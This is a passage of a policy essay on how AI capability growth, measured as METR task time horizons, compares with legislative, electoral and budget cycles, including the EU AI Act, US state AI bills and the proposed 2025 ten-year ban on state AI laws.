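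Time horizons don't measure risk either. METR found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter on tasks where a model operates a computer by looking at the screen, and the January note puts one 2025 model's horizon for making real coffee at about two minutes. Doubling the horizon also doesn't double the amount of work AI can take over. A model that needs human help half as often may fail in more complicated ways, so each failure takes longer to sort out. The horizon is even more weakly linked to danger. A fraudster who needs a convincing email gains nothing when a model moves from one-hour tasks to eight-hour ones, while someone attacking a computer network may gain a great deal.

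The formula is more useful backwards. A body can decide how much growth its rule could survive and work out how soon it has to be able to change the rule:

longest workable horizon = doubling time × log₂(tolerable growth)

If a testing rule would still make sense after tenfold growth in task length but not beyond, its horizon can be at most 12 months at the current pace, or about 23 months at the slower one, including the time to write it. A process as long as the AI Act's would use up all of that time before the rule was adopted, so a body with that lead time should keep such a rule out of the statute or put it somewhere officials can change it faster.

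### Whether to act now or wait

Waiting is the most contested of the three responses. The economics of waiting began in 1974, when Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher considered whether to build on a piece of wilderness. Building destroys the wilderness, but a society that preserves it can still build later. So even if building looks worthwhile on average, people should want some extra benefit before they agree to it, because waiting preserves a choice that new information may make valuable. Economists call the worth of that choice "option value".

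As an invented example, suppose a legislature is considering a rule that would last ten years and has an even chance of fitting the technology. The rule would do 10 units of good a year if it fits and 6 units of harm a year if it doesn't. After a year, the legislature would know whether it fits. The legislature could adopt the rule now with no way to repeal it, adopt it now and repeal it after a year if it fits badly, or wait a year and adopt it only if it fits.

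| Choice | Ordinary case | With a possible disaster in year one |
|---|---|---|
| Adopt now, no way to change it | 20 | −30 |
| Adopt now, repeal after a year if it fits badly | 47 | −3 |
| Wait a year, adopt only if it fits | 45 | −55 |

In the ordinary case, the usual argument for patience holds. Adopting the rule now yields 20 (half of 100 minus half of 60), while waiting yields 45 (half of 90). But waiting is better mostly because we assumed that nobody can undo the rule. If the legislature can repeal it after a year, acting now is slightly better.

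The last column adds a 10% chance, in the first year only, of a disaster that only a well-fitting rule would prevent, with a loss of 1,000. Waiting is then the worst choice, behind even a rule that nobody can change. In the ordinary case, waiting is better than acting at once only if the legislature learns something during the year. Otherwise it would face the same gamble for nine years instead of ten, which is worth 18 rather than 20.

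Rinehart uses this theory to argue for restraint. He borrows the idea of a real option from corporate finance, where being able to postpone an investment is valuable to a firm, and argues that regulators who hold back keep their authority for when they know more. His article appeared early in 2025, when American states already had 444 AI bills pending, after 636 in all of 2024. He also thinks little is lost by waiting, since more than 500 federal notices, standards and other documents already bear on AI. The more existing law covers, the less a country loses while it waits for a new one.

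But he counts the flexibility that a new rule destroys and leaves out the flexibility that the technology destroys. Robert Pindyck's work on the timing of environmental policy includes both. A power station cannot recover the money it spends on expensive filters, which is a reason to wait before requiring them. Pollution that stays in the atmosphere for centuries is a reason to act early. Which reason is stronger has to be estimated case by case, so the theory does not favour delay in general.

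Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman apply the same concern to powerful new technologies in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*. In their model, a technology raises productivity but may turn out to be disastrously open to misuse, and some of the damage cannot be undone. The best policy is to adopt it gradually and speed up as people learn that it is safe. A technology that promises faster growth can even call for slower adoption, because a more productive economy has more to lose. Rinehart wants regulators to wait and see, while Acemoglu and Lensman want users to do so. Both positions follow from option value, but they conflict because governments usually need some kind of rule to slow adoption. The paper offers a model, not evidence about AI, and the model would support slow adoption less strongly if people could learn about the dangers only by using the technology widely.

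### Leicht's case that it is too early

Leicht makes the most careful argument for holding back on comprehensive AI law, though he is not against regulation. He wrote in July 2025, just after the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposed ban on state AI laws, and was glad the ban had failed. He worries that nobody knows enough about advanced AI to write the detailed part of a major law.

He begins with how much of such a law depends on the technical details. In mid-2025, AI seemed to be heading towards agents trained heavily by trial and error that use a lot of computing power while they work. If that continued, jobs would probably disappear one sector at a time, starting where results are easy to check, and data on how people do their work would become valuable. A government could write rules on retraining and data sales to prepare for this. But few of those rules would suit a different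 kind of AI, or even the same kind trained differently.

Leicht thinks officials mostly could not tell in time which kind they are dealing with. Spending on chips gives little warning, because the same chips serve many approaches, and public data on computing would not have revealed the shift to models that reason at length before answering. Research papers also give little warning, since a breakthrough sometimes becomes known only after a company has built it into a product. The effects on jobs, growth and safety are easier to observe, but they may come too late, because a small improvement could turn systems that were almost useful enough into ones that change a whole industry.

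Transparency rules would work under any technical approach, but he doubts they can do enough. Even legal liability, which sounds general, is much easier to apply to ordinary products than to AI agents that act on their own. He is also sceptical of laws that take effect only when a measured condition is met. He therefore has no comprehensive law to recommend, which he admits is unsatisfying.

Leicht has mostly been right about the technology in the eighteen months since he wrote. METR's preferred estimate of how long the task time horizon takes to double has roughly halved, and a law written around the 2025 pace would already need changing. His case for waiting is weaker. Option value justifies waiting when the wait will bring information, but his own account of the indicators suggests it may not bring enough in time. He does not say what evidence would show that a technical approach will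 last, or by when it might appear, so a legislature that accepted his argument could be just as unsure in 2030.

### When waiting cannot be undone

People who favour acting now point to several things that a later law could not reverse. Once a company publishes a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), nobody can recall the copies. A later law also could not undo the deaths caused by a large enough disaster. And an industry can become too entrenched to regulate easily, as Collingridge warned.

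Lead time makes waiting more harmful than it looks. If a law takes three years to write and another two to apply, a legislature that waits one year before starting has no law in force for six years. It can reduce that harm by training inspectors and drafting text while it waits. This work commits nobody to a final rule, and it lets the government move sooner if the evidence favours acting. Some of the work would go unused, but paying for it seems better than starting the whole five-year process after the evidence arrives.

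Xavier suggests deciding risk by risk, which is better than asking whether it is too early to regulate AI as a whole. Some harms, such as scams and non-consensual sexual images, are already happening, and he thinks they justify immediate safeguards. For risks that have not yet appeared, he suggests that institutions watch for signs and agree in advance how to respond. He recommends reviewing the arrangements every quarter or half-year. His scheme is meant for ministries, courts and agencies governing their own use of AI, and nobody has tested it, so it does not show that a parliament could keep to that schedule.

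His division fits well with weighing the gains from waiting against the losses. If a legislature delays a law on AI-generated sexual images for another year, it will learn little, and more people will be harmed in the meantime. With a danger nobody has yet observed, a year of testing could change what the rule ought to say, so delay is more useful, but it may also lead to far more harm. The choice for that kind of danger depends on a probability that no one can estimate well.

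## Legislatures: procedure, elections and the working life of a statute

How far ahead a legislature has to plan depends on how quickly it can pass a law and how long the law then stays as written. Under the European Union's ordinary legislative procedure, the Commission proposes a law, and Parliament and the Council of member states have to agree on a single text. The European Parliament's *Developments and trends in the ordinary legislative procedure* gives average times from proposal to signature for the 415 laws that the two institutions signed between July 2019 and June 2024.

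| Laws | Average time in months |
|---|---|
| All | 20 |
| All except urgent ones | 24 |
| Agreed in the first round | 17 |
| Agreed in the first round, except urgent ones | 20 |
| Agreed early in the second round | 39 |
| Urgent | 1.7 |

About 86% of these laws passed in the first round. Ordinary law-making probably slowed down from the previous term, when first-round laws took an average of 18 months (European Parliamentary Research Service, *average length of time taken for files under the OLP*, 2024). The overall average has since fallen slightly, but Parliament hardly used its urgent procedure before 2019 and then used it often for Brexit, the pandemic and the war in Ukraine. Without those files, the average is 20 months.

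The AI Act also passed in the first round, but it took nearly 38 months, almost twice as long as usual. The Omnibus that postponed parts of it took under eight months. The European Parliamentary Research Service's *Adoption of OLP acts* (2025) reports that 118 laws passed without the usual three-way negotiations in the 2019–2024 term, up from 28 in the term before. Parliament concedes that urgency "sometimes compromised full democratic scrutiny".

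The averages also leave out proposals that did not pass. The Commission withdrew 43 proposals during the term. Another, on coordinating national social security systems, dates from 2016. Negotiators reached a deal on it twice, the Council rejected both, and it was still unfinished at the 2019 and 2024 elections. A planner who allows 20 months for a new AI law is assuming that it will pass.

Figures for the United States are less complete. *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) covers 684 federal documents from AGORA, an archive of AI laws and policies. Several were enacted more than a year after being proposed. The longest time reported is 664 days, for a provision on research fellowships in flood forecasting, and a law on AI training for government purchasing staff took 445 days. The paper gives no average. At the current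 pace, the task time horizon would double about six times in 664 days.

Those were small provisions that few people had reason to oppose, so a broad AI law could easily take longer. The method would measure this poorly, because unfinished bills lapse at the end of each two-year Congress. A sponsor who reintroduces a bill in three successive Congresses may have worked on it for five years, but counting from the last introduction would give two at most.

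### American states

State legislatures have much shorter decision cycles. According to Ballotpedia's *Dates of 2026 state legislative sessions*, 46 meet every year, while Montana, Nevada, North Dakota and Texas meet only in odd-numbered years. Texas passed a broad AI law in 2025, so unless the governor calls a special session, legislators cannot change it before January 2027.

A legislature that meets less often does not necessarily pass fewer laws. Jamison and Palacios Figueroa (2026), in *More Than 1,000 AI Bills Later*, looked at the five most common AI topics of 2025. Texas, whose legislature meets every other year, considered 41 bills on these topics and enacted more than a quarter of them. New York, whose legislature meets every year, considered 76 and passed few.

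Most state legislatures group two yearly meetings into one session. MultiState's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Legislation*, a bill tracker, counts 44 states that began the second year of a session in 2026. Unfinished bills from 2025 carried over in 23 of those states, and sponsors had to reintroduce them in the other 21.

How many AI bills the states pass depends heavily on what counts as one. These are four counts for 2025.

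| Who counted | What they counted | Introduced | Enacted |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiState | anything related to AI, broadly defined | 1,208 | 145 |
| New York University's Center on Technology Policy | AI laws, without data-centre laws | not given | 159 |
| National Conference of State Legislatures | AI measures | over 1,000 | about 100 |
| Future of Privacy Forum | bills that affect private companies | 210 | 20 |

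The New York University figure comes from Brennen's *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (2026). The legislatures' own count comes from a Cato Institute article, and the narrowest count comes from the Future of Privacy Forum's *The State of State AI*. A company that wants to know how much new law it faces should probably look at the narrowest count. MultiState counted 635 bills and 99 laws in 2024, so the share that passed fell from 16% to 12% as the number of bills nearly doubled. Lawmakers introduced more than 1,500 bills in 2026, according to Engine's *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026). By 1 July they had enacted 109 AI laws on Brennen's count, 12 fewer than by the same date in 2025.

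The states can clearly respond to a new problem within a year. But these counts measure how often legislators add laws, not how often they revisit existing ones.

### How long a statute stays as written

Lawmakers revisit existing laws much less often, at least important ones. Three European laws on subjects close to AI lasted for decades before lawmakers adopted a successor.

| Law | Adopted | Successor adopted | Years between |
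|---|---|---|---|
| Product Liability Directive | 1985 | 2024 | 39 |
| Data Protection Directive | 1995 | 2016 | about 20 |
| E-Commerce Directive (liability of online services) | 2000 | 2022 | 22 |

The replacement laws also took time to apply. Companies had until May 2018 to comply with the new data protection law, and the new product liability rules, which cover software, apply only to products sold from 9 December 2026. These are hand-picked examples of laws that lasted. Lawmakers reopened the AI Act and Colorado's AI law within about two years, before the main duties of either applied. Nobody yet knows how long an AI law lasts once companies have reorganised around it.

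A required review doesn't guarantee that a law will change. About three quarters of the EU acts adopted between January 2022 and September 2024 contain a review clause, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2024), but that figure doesn't measure how many change as a result. Courts can also cut a law's life short without the legislature having any say. According to *Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026), federal judges have blocked laws on AI-generated election material in Hawaii and California on free-speech grounds.

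A law that takes two years to pass and two more to apply, and then lasts 20 years, requires a planning horizon of 24 years. State legislators think in shorter spans. In *Keeping Pace with AI* (Mukherjee 2026), the New York senator Michelle Hinchey asks how to avoid regretting inaction in "five years or 10 years or two years". Even two years is longer than anyone can forecast AI capabilities with much precision.

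### What voters explain

Many people blame elections for short-sighted government. The best-known version of the argument comes from the economist William Nordhaus (1975), in *The Political Business Cycle*. He assumed that voters judge a government by unemployment and inflation, and that they remember recent years better than earlier ones. In simplified form, for a four-year term:

votes = w₁g₁ + w₂g₂ + w₃g₃ + w₄g₄

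Here g is how satisfied voters are with the economy in each year and w is that year's weight on election day. If voters' memory fades by half each year, the weights are 1/8, 1/4, 1/2 and 1, so a good final year earns eight times as many votes as an equally good first year. Anything after the election earns none. A government that wants votes will therefore accept high unemployment early on, which brings inflation down, and produce a boom just before the vote. Nordhaus concluded that democracies would, over time, have more inflation than is good for them.

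The AI Act's duties for high-risk systems will apply more than six years after the Act was proposed, so politicians in office when it was proposed might get complaints about the cost during that term but no credit for the protection.

The evidence for Nordhaus's cycle is mixed. He tested it on nine countries from 1947 to 1972, checking whether unemployment rose in the first half of each term and fell in the second. The pattern was marked in Germany, New Zealand and the United States, modest in France and Sweden, and absent in Australia, Britain, Canada and Japan. Alberto Alesina and Nouriel Roubini's *Political Cycles in OECD Economies* (1992) tested 18 countries and found little sign of the cycle in growth or unemployment, though inflation tended to rise after elections. This may be because voters are not so easily fooled, or because governments control unemployment rather badly. Governments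 control spending better, and the evidence for election effects on spending is somewhat stronger.

Voters seem to undervalue prevention. *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra, 2009) found that American voters rewarded the president's party for spending on disaster relief but not on preparedness, even though a dollar of preparedness prevented about 15 dollars in later damage. Testing AI models before release is also a form of preparedness, so a government that hires inspectors to do it should not expect much credit from voters.

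In a survey experiment reported in *Why Do Citizens Discount the Future?* (2012), Alan Jacobs and Scott Matthews found that people preferred policies with earlier benefits, mostly because they doubted that later ones would ever arrive. There was little sign of plain impatience. If that is right, a government can win support for a long-term policy by making its promises more believable, for example by giving the work to a body that the next government can't easily abolish.

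Jacobs had already shown that governments sometimes accept early costs for later gains. *Governing for the Long Term* (2011), his study of pensions in Britain, Canada, Germany and the United States, gives three conditions for this: leaders feel reasonably safe at the next election, they believe the investment will pay off, and the groups that would bear the cost cannot block it. In the late 1990s, Canada's federal and provincial governments agreed to raise pension contributions from about 6% of covered earnings to 9.9%, to build a fund for pensioners decades later. The federal Liberals faced a divided opposition and won the next election.

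Pensions are easier to plan for than AI. Officials in 1997 knew roughly how many Canadians would be over 65 in 2030, but nobody knows what AI will be able to do by then. Leaders who feel secure in office may still refuse to pay for a benefit they cannot describe.

### What parties and procedure explain

Party competition explains sudden reversals better than it explains delay. Alesina and Roubini found that left- and right-wing governments produced different results. American AI policy fits this pattern, since Executive Order 14110 and the Diffusion Rule both ended after the presidency changed hands.

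A law that both parties support will probably last longer. Brennen reports that in 2026, eight states under full Republican control and six under full Democratic control passed laws on companion chatbots or similar services, most of which require warnings that the chatbot is not human. Only states where Democrats hold power have passed laws on frontier models, the most advanced AI models. I expect the chatbot laws to last longer than the frontier model laws, but nobody can test that yet.

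Procedure explains much of the remaining delay. When a legislature's term ends, unfinished bills often lapse, whatever voters or parties think of them. A set of AI bills lapsed this way in South Korea in May 2024, and the new National Assembly had to start again. Elections can also work as deadlines. EU negotiators drew up a timetable to finish a long-blocked package of migration laws before the 2024 European elections, and Parliament approved the AI Act three months before those elections.

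China offers a rough check on how much elections slow broad AI laws, because its national leaders face no competitive elections. The State Council, China's cabinet, listed a general AI law in its legislative plans for 2023 and 2024 but dropped it from the 2025 plan. Elections therefore can't be the whole reason such laws are slow, and agreeing on their content is hard under any system.

### Planning duties in South Korea and Japan

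Because a statute can stay in force for a long time, some legislatures order the government to keep planning. South Korea's AI Basic Act requires the science minister to draw up a basic plan for AI every three years, with the approval of a national committee that the president chairs. The Assembly passed the Act on 26 December 2024, and it took effect on 22 January 2026.

Japan's parliament passed its AI law on 28 May 2025, three months after the cabinet submitted it, and the law took full effect on 1 September. It requires a basic plan but sets no interval for revising it. The cabinet adopted the first plan on 23 December 2025 and intends to revise it every year for the time being.

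| | South Korea | Japan |
|---|---|---|
| Interval between plans | three years | one year, for now |
| Who sets the interval | the legislature | the cabinet |
| Growth in task length over one interval, at the current pace | about 1,000-fold | about 10-fold |

Japan's yearly revision suits the technology far better than Korea's three-year plan. Three years works for universities, power supply and the training of inspectors, but any passage about what models can do will be out of date long before the next plan. Korea's plan is harder to neglect, though, because the minister has to produce it whoever is president, while a Japanese cabinet that loses interest in AI can let the yearly revision slip without breaking the law. A legislature could combine the two by requiring a full plan every three years and a short update every year.

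### Executive action as the fast substitute

Governments that cannot wait for a statute use powers they already have. China's internet regulator published draft rules for generative AI on 11 April 2023. The final Interim Measures, issued by seven agencies in July, took effect on 15 August, 126 days after the draft. The agencies also softened the text, removing a three-month deadline for companies to retrain a model that had produced banned content.

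Rules made quickly can last if the same people stay in power. The Chinese measures have been fairly stable despite being labelled "interim", and regulators have built on them, for instance with rules on labelling AI-generated content that applied from September 2025.

In the United States, AI policy often doesn't go through the legislature. In June 2026 President Trump signed an order for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to the strongest models up to 30 days before release. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. The order disclaims any licensing requirement, but an October analysis in Lawfare, a legal publication, described the outcome as a licensing system in practice.

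No legislature could have acted that fast, and if a model were dangerous, speed would matter more than procedure. But a company planning a release could not have looked up the conditions in advance, and its customers lost a product for nineteen days. In early November the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework, according to the technology news outlet The Information. State laws on frontier models at least specify what a developer has to do, but Brennen notes that the same administration has consistently opposed them.

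Ordinary executive rules change too. *Between Niti and Nyaya* (Gaikwad, Aragula and colleagues, 2026) traces the rules for US federal agencies' own use of AI. A 2024 memorandum required agencies to tell people about certain uses of AI and let them opt out, but its replacement in April 2025 dropped both duties. The paper also cites a review that could verify agencies had carried out fewer than 40% of 45 federal AI requirements.

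### What belongs in a statute

One of those federal duties has lasted. Agencies have had to keep an inventory of their AI systems since December 2020, through two changes of president. The duty has probably survived because an inventory costs little, offends few people and requires no assumptions about how the AI works. Disclosure duties therefore suit a statute well. The frontier-model laws of California, New York and Illinois rely on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

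Institutions, powers and rights also suit a statute. An agency needs a legal basis that the next government can't remove with a memorandum, and inspectors need a clear right to enter a company and see its models. North Carolina's framework for responsible AI directs state agencies to notify people whom AI may affect, but it creates no enforceable right, as Gaikwad and colleagues point out. A person who never gets the notice has no remedy under the framework.

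Numbers in statutes go out of date. Under the US Electronic Communications Privacy Act of 1986, police need a warrant for emails that a provider has stored for 180 days or less, but can get older ones more easily. This distinction made some sense when storage was expensive and people rarely left messages on a server. A federal appeals court ruled in 2010 that the Constitution requires a warrant for older emails too, but Congress left the number in the text.

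California has partly repeated the mistake. Its frontier-model law, SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026 and defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations. On Kaplan's figures, most of Anthropic's 2026 models fall outside that definition. This matters less for the duty to publish a safety framework, which applies to any company that has trained at least one model above the threshold. But the duty to publish a report with each new frontier model may not cover many of the models people use. South Korea's legislature left its threshold to a presidential decree, which also uses 10^26, but the government can change it without a vote in the Assembly.

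Test methods are even less suited to a statute, because models learn to recognise tests and the best tests soon become too easy. A statute can instead require a developer to let outsiders choose the tests and run them on its models.

Keeping numbers in the law has advantages. Companies know whether the law applies to them, and a minister under pressure from industry cannot quietly raise a threshold until the law covers nobody. Legislators who distrust the next government may reasonably prefer an outdated number to one it can change at will. If they do let the government change the number, they could reduce the risk by specifying in the statute who may change it, on what evidence, and by how much at a time.

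## Budget cycles and the horizons they impose

A statute can create an agency to test AI models, but the agency can hire only as many testers as its budget pays for. The budget calendar is the same for AI as for roads or pensions. An agency has to state its needs a year or more ahead, whether or not anyone can foresee them.

### Four budget periods

Congress funds the day-to-day work of most US agencies one fiscal year at a time, and each fiscal year starts on 1 October. If the spending bills are late, Congress usually passes a continuing resolution, which continues funding at roughly the previous year's rate.

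The UK Treasury sets departments' budgets for several years at once in a spending review. The 2025 review covers day-to-day spending up to the 2028–29 financial year and investment for one year longer. The government plans a new review every two years, a form of rolling planning in which each review will replace the final part of the previous one.

The European Union sets spending limits for seven years at a time. The European Commission proposed the 2021–2027 framework in May 2018, so some of its assumptions will be more than nine years old when it ends. ChatGPT was released in the framework's second year. In July 2025, the Commission proposed the next framework, which would run to the end of 2034.

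The fourth period, usually ten years, is used for estimates rather than funding. When Congress considers a bill, the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), its non-partisan forecaster, estimates how the bill would change federal revenue and spending over that period. The ten years are mostly custom, since the 1974 budget law only requires Congress's yearly budget plan to cover five.

| Budget | Years covered | How often it is redone | Main obstacle to a change midway |
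|---|---|---|---|
| US appropriations | 1 | every year | committees in Congress have to agree to large shifts |
| UK spending review | 3 to 4 | every two years, as planned | the Treasury has to agree |
| EU framework | 7 | every seven years | all member states have to agree |
| US scoring window | 10 | moves forward each year | none, since it is only an estimate |

### A defence budget from request to spending

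A one-year budget can need a three-year planning horizon because officials start work on it so early. The US Defense Department's budget process has four phases: planning, programming (turning plans into specific programmes), budgeting and execution. The *Final Report* (2024) of the Commission on PPBE Reform, which Congress set up to study the process, describes how the yearly cycles overlap. While officials build the programme for fiscal year 2027, they may also be finishing the 2026 budget, defending the 2025 one in Congress and spending the money for 2024.

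These are the approximate dates for the 2027 budget, if every step is on time.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| By September 2024 | an armed service starts building its 2027 programme |
| February 2025 | the Secretary of Defense's planning guidance is due |
| Summer 2025 | the service submits its programme for review |
| Autumn 2025 | the Secretary's office reviews and prices it |
| February 2026 | the president sends the budget to Congress |
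| 1 October 2026 | the fiscal year starts |
| 30 September 2027 | the last day to commit one-year operating money |

Suppose an officer requested money in this budget to test AI tools. In early 2025, when the guidance was due, the best models had a task time horizon of around 50 minutes. By November 2026, the second month of the fiscal year, that horizon had grown nearly fifty times longer, to about a working week. Any particular tests described in the request had probably become too easy before anyone could pay for them.

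The Commission heard that an issue often takes two years, and sometimes four or more, to go through the whole process. It also heard that officials find it hard to predict which technology will be available in three to six months, let alone in two to four years. That difficulty fits the record of AI forecasts fairly well.

Officials can change the plan before the fiscal year starts, even at a late stage, if senior leaders care enough and everyone agrees. Once the year has started, the department can move money between programmes, but this can take many months, and larger shifts need the approval of all the congressional defence committees. A late budget adds to the delay because continuing resolutions generally forbid new projects. Beginning with fiscal year 1977, Congress moved the start of the fiscal year from July to October to give itself more time, but its budgets are still late.

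Some of the people the Commission interviewed blamed the planning phase rather than the length of the process. They thought planning sometimes failed to produce a programme that would fit the likely budget, which forced constant changes later. The department also often has only two to four weeks to price its budget, when six to eight would be best. On this view, cutting months out of the calendar could make the budgets worse.

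The Commission mostly proposed giving managers more freedom late in the process. They would be able to carry 5% of operating money into a second year, move somewhat larger sums without asking Congress first, and start some new projects under a continuing resolution. These changes don't require better technology forecasts, so they are a sensible model for AI. But Congress restricts such transfers to keep control over how the department spends public money, so every gain in speed reduces its oversight.

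### Whether longer budgets work better

Many governments have supplemented their yearly budget with a three-to-five-year plan, which the World Bank calls a medium-term expenditure framework. Simple versions set only total spending, fuller ones set limits for each ministry, and the most advanced also link funding to results. In a presentation of the World Bank's study, Biletska (2013) reported that two-thirds of countries had some kind of framework by 2008. The Bank had been promoting these frameworks since the 1990s, although hardly anyone had tested whether they caused any improvement.

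In *Beyond the annual budget*, Biletska, Brumby and colleagues compared countries with and without frameworks from 1990 to 2008. Because countries adopted them at different times, the researchers could also compare each country with its own past. Frameworks improved budget balances, and the fuller versions helped more. There was weaker evidence that frameworks improved how governments allocated money or what they got for it. Countries that adopt a framework may also be improving their financial management in other ways, and this kind of comparison can only partly rule that out.

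In sub-Saharan Africa, early successes often faded, partly because outsiders had pushed for the reforms and partly because the data and forecasts were poor. A multi-year plan is hard to keep to if its forecast is wrong by the second year.

In 1940, 44 American states budgeted for two years at a time. Fewer than half do now, and most of those that switched did so as their legislatures began to meet every year. The National Conference of State Legislatures reviewed the states' experience and found neither annual nor two-year budgeting clearly better. It concluded that officials' commitment to running the system well mattered more than the length of the cycle.

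Official forecasts also become less accurate the further ahead they look. CBO's reviews of its own record show that its typical error on federal revenue is roughly twice as large five or six years ahead as it is for the coming year, mainly because it cannot predict when recessions will come. This error is modest compared with that of AI forecasts, which can be off by a factor of four within about a year. A ten-year estimate is therefore not useful for deciding what a testing agency will need to buy, though it can still be useful for tax revenue.

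None of this research examined how quickly a government can respond to something it did not expect, which is the question that matters most for AI. A framework may keep deficits down by making it harder to move money.

### Long stability and sudden jumps

Most budgets change little from year to year. The Wales Centre for Public Policy's *Medium term fiscal and budget frameworks* attributes this to incrementalism, in which officials argue over small additions and hardly examine existing spending, so old patterns persist after needs have changed.

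In *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993), the political scientists Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones argued that policy stays stable for long periods and then changes abruptly. Politicians can attend to only a few subjects at once, so they leave most of them to specialists with an interest in keeping things as they are. When a crisis or a new way of seeing the problem draws wide attention, outsiders join in and the old arrangement can collapse quickly. Baumgartner, Jones and their colleagues later found the same pattern in the budgets of several countries. Most yearly changes were tiny, but very large ones were far more common than a bell curve would predict.

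An AI agency should therefore expect years of small increases and perhaps one chance at a large one. The theory does not predict when that chance will come, but it suggests that the agency should have a costed plan ready and ask then for several years of funding, because attention will probably move on before the next budget.

### How governments pay for AI testing

Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models for the government, began as a taskforce on advanced AI, funded partway through a multi-year budget settlement. The 2021 spending review had fixed departments' budgets until 2025, but this did not stop ministers from announcing £100 million for the taskforce in April 2023, less than five months after ChatGPT's release.

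The taskforce became an institute that November. The government promised to keep the institute's funding at the 2024–25 level each year for the rest of the decade, as long as the institute could show that it still needed the money. That is a long commitment for a new body. It has outlasted a change of governing party, but it is a promise by ministers and not a law.

The American counterpart has had less money and less certainty. The Commerce Department announced its AI Safety Institute in November 2023, one month into the 2024 fiscal year. Congress passed that year's spending bill in March 2024 and allowed up to $10 million for the institute. The Biden administration asked for nearly $50 million for 2025, but Congress passed no regular spending bill for that year and extended the previous levels to the end of September 2025. In June 2025 the department renamed the institute the Center for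 AI Standards and Innovation.

Even a steady budget buys less testing as models improve, because testing them takes longer tasks. Suppose a tester times people on its tasks as METR does, with four attempts at each, and pays them a hypothetical $100 an hour. Timing 100 tasks that each take 50 minutes costs about $33,000. Timing 100 tasks that each take a working week costs $1.6 million, almost a sixth of a $10 million budget. A tester can save money by using fewer long tasks or relying on experts' estimates, but its measurements become less certain.

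Both countries can move money within the year. A British department can shift funds with the Treasury's consent and ask Parliament for more. An American agency usually has to notify or persuade congressional committees first. That is slow if a new model appears in June and the government wants to test it before its July release.

According to the Commission on PPBE Reform, France makes its defence programmes hold back part of their money for unexpected events, and Australia plans about 20% more defence purchases than it can pay for, so that it can bring some forward when others run late. A testing institute could copy the French approach by promising salaries for several years, since good testers are hard to hire on short contracts, and keeping a reserve for computing power and urgent tests. A finance ministry would probably object, often rightly, that idle reserves are the first thing to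 cut in a bad year.

### The proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws

In May 2025, Republicans on the House Energy and Commerce Committee used a budget bill to propose an AI policy that had little to do with money. Their text, published on 11 May, would have barred states for ten years after the bill became law from enforcing laws that specifically regulate AI. The committee approved it three days later (Hendrix, 2025, *US House Committee Advances 10-Year Moratorium on State AI Regulation*). The House passed the whole bill on 22 May by 215 votes to 214.

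The sponsors used a reconciliation bill, a special kind of budget bill that changes taxes and spending, because it needs only a simple majority in the Senate. Ordinary bills usually need 60 of the 100 members to end debate. But the Senate's Byrd rule removes from reconciliation bills anything that does not affect the budget, or whose budget effect is "merely incidental" to some other purpose. The House text placed the ban beside $500 million for the Commerce Department to modernise its computer systems. Weil (2025), in *The House Reconciliation Bill’s AI Preemption Clearly Violates the Byrd Rule*, found it hard to believe that updating one department's software required a ten-year ban on state law.

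Senators then rewrote the ban as a condition on federal money. Axios (2025) reported on 22 June that Senate officials had accepted that version under the Byrd rule. The text now called the ban a "temporary pause", Axios reported the next day, but it still lasted ten years. The two sides disagreed about how much money was at stake. Insurance Journal (2025) reported that the revised text only kept states that regulate AI out of a new $500 million fund, while Democrats on the Senate Commerce Committee insisted in *New Cruz Budget Reconciliation Bill Same as the Old* (2025) that it still threatened $42 billion in broadband grants.

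Some supporters wanted a shorter ban, including Governor Polis of Colorado, who preferred two to four years. At the end of June, Senators Ted Cruz, who led the effort, and Marsha Blackburn, a Republican critic, agreed on five years with more exceptions, including one for children's online safety. Blackburn abandoned the deal almost at once. Early on 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban. Leicht thought the fight had been much closer than the final vote.

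Even the shortest of these versions was long for AI. Over two years, the task time horizon would grow about 11-fold at the older pace and about 100-fold at the current one. A simple majority could have enacted the ban, but repealing it early through an ordinary bill would in practice have needed 60 votes in the Senate. As Frazier and Thierer (2025) stress in *Understanding the Proposed AI Moratorium*, Congress could still have passed its own AI law in the meantime, and states could have kept enforcing general laws on fraud or discrimination. But the ban relied on Congress to act where it had not acted before, and it set no deadline for doing so.

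### Where the ten years came from

The ban may have been set at ten years because the budget bill covered ten, though this is only an inference. The committee had instructions to find $880 billion in savings over ten years, and budget rules sometimes determine how long a law lasts. The Byrd rule bars a reconciliation bill from raising deficits after the period it covers, which is largely why Congress wrote the 2001 tax cuts to expire at the end of 2010.

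That reason hardly applies to a ban on state laws, which costs the federal government little or nothing. A ban starting when the president signed the bill on 4 July 2025 would also have lasted until July 2035, past the end of the bill's budget period on 30 September 2034. By contrast, the Senate committee's text renewed the government's power to auction radio spectrum only through 2034, according to Roll Call's *AI regulation moratorium dropped in Senate budget package* (2025).

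The ten-year length of the House's proposed ban on state AI laws more likely came from internet policy than from the budget window. At a hearing on 8 May, three days before the House text appeared, Cruz praised what he called a ten-year ban on internet taxes that Congress passed in 1998, and asked technology executives whether they would support a "10-year learning period" for AI. Thierer, then at the R Street Institute, a think tank, had proposed a learning period a year earlier with the same law in mind. Cruz also planned to put a ten-year ban in a separate bill unrelated to the budget.

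This evidence is not conclusive. Zweifel-Keegan, in *Policy analysis*, thinks the two chambers had been coordinating, so Cruz may already have known the House's number when he asked his question. But Cruz's explanation doesn't mention the budget period, and neither do those of Representative Jay Obernolte, a leading supporter in the House. The budget process explains why the ban needed only a simple majority and why it became a condition on grants, but probably not why it lasted ten years.

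Cruz also had the precedent wrong. Zweifel-Keegan points out that the 1998 ban first ran for three years. Congress renewed it several times and made it permanent in 2016, after seeing how online business had developed. A three-year ban on state AI laws would still have been long, but states would have regained their powers unless Congress voted to extend it.

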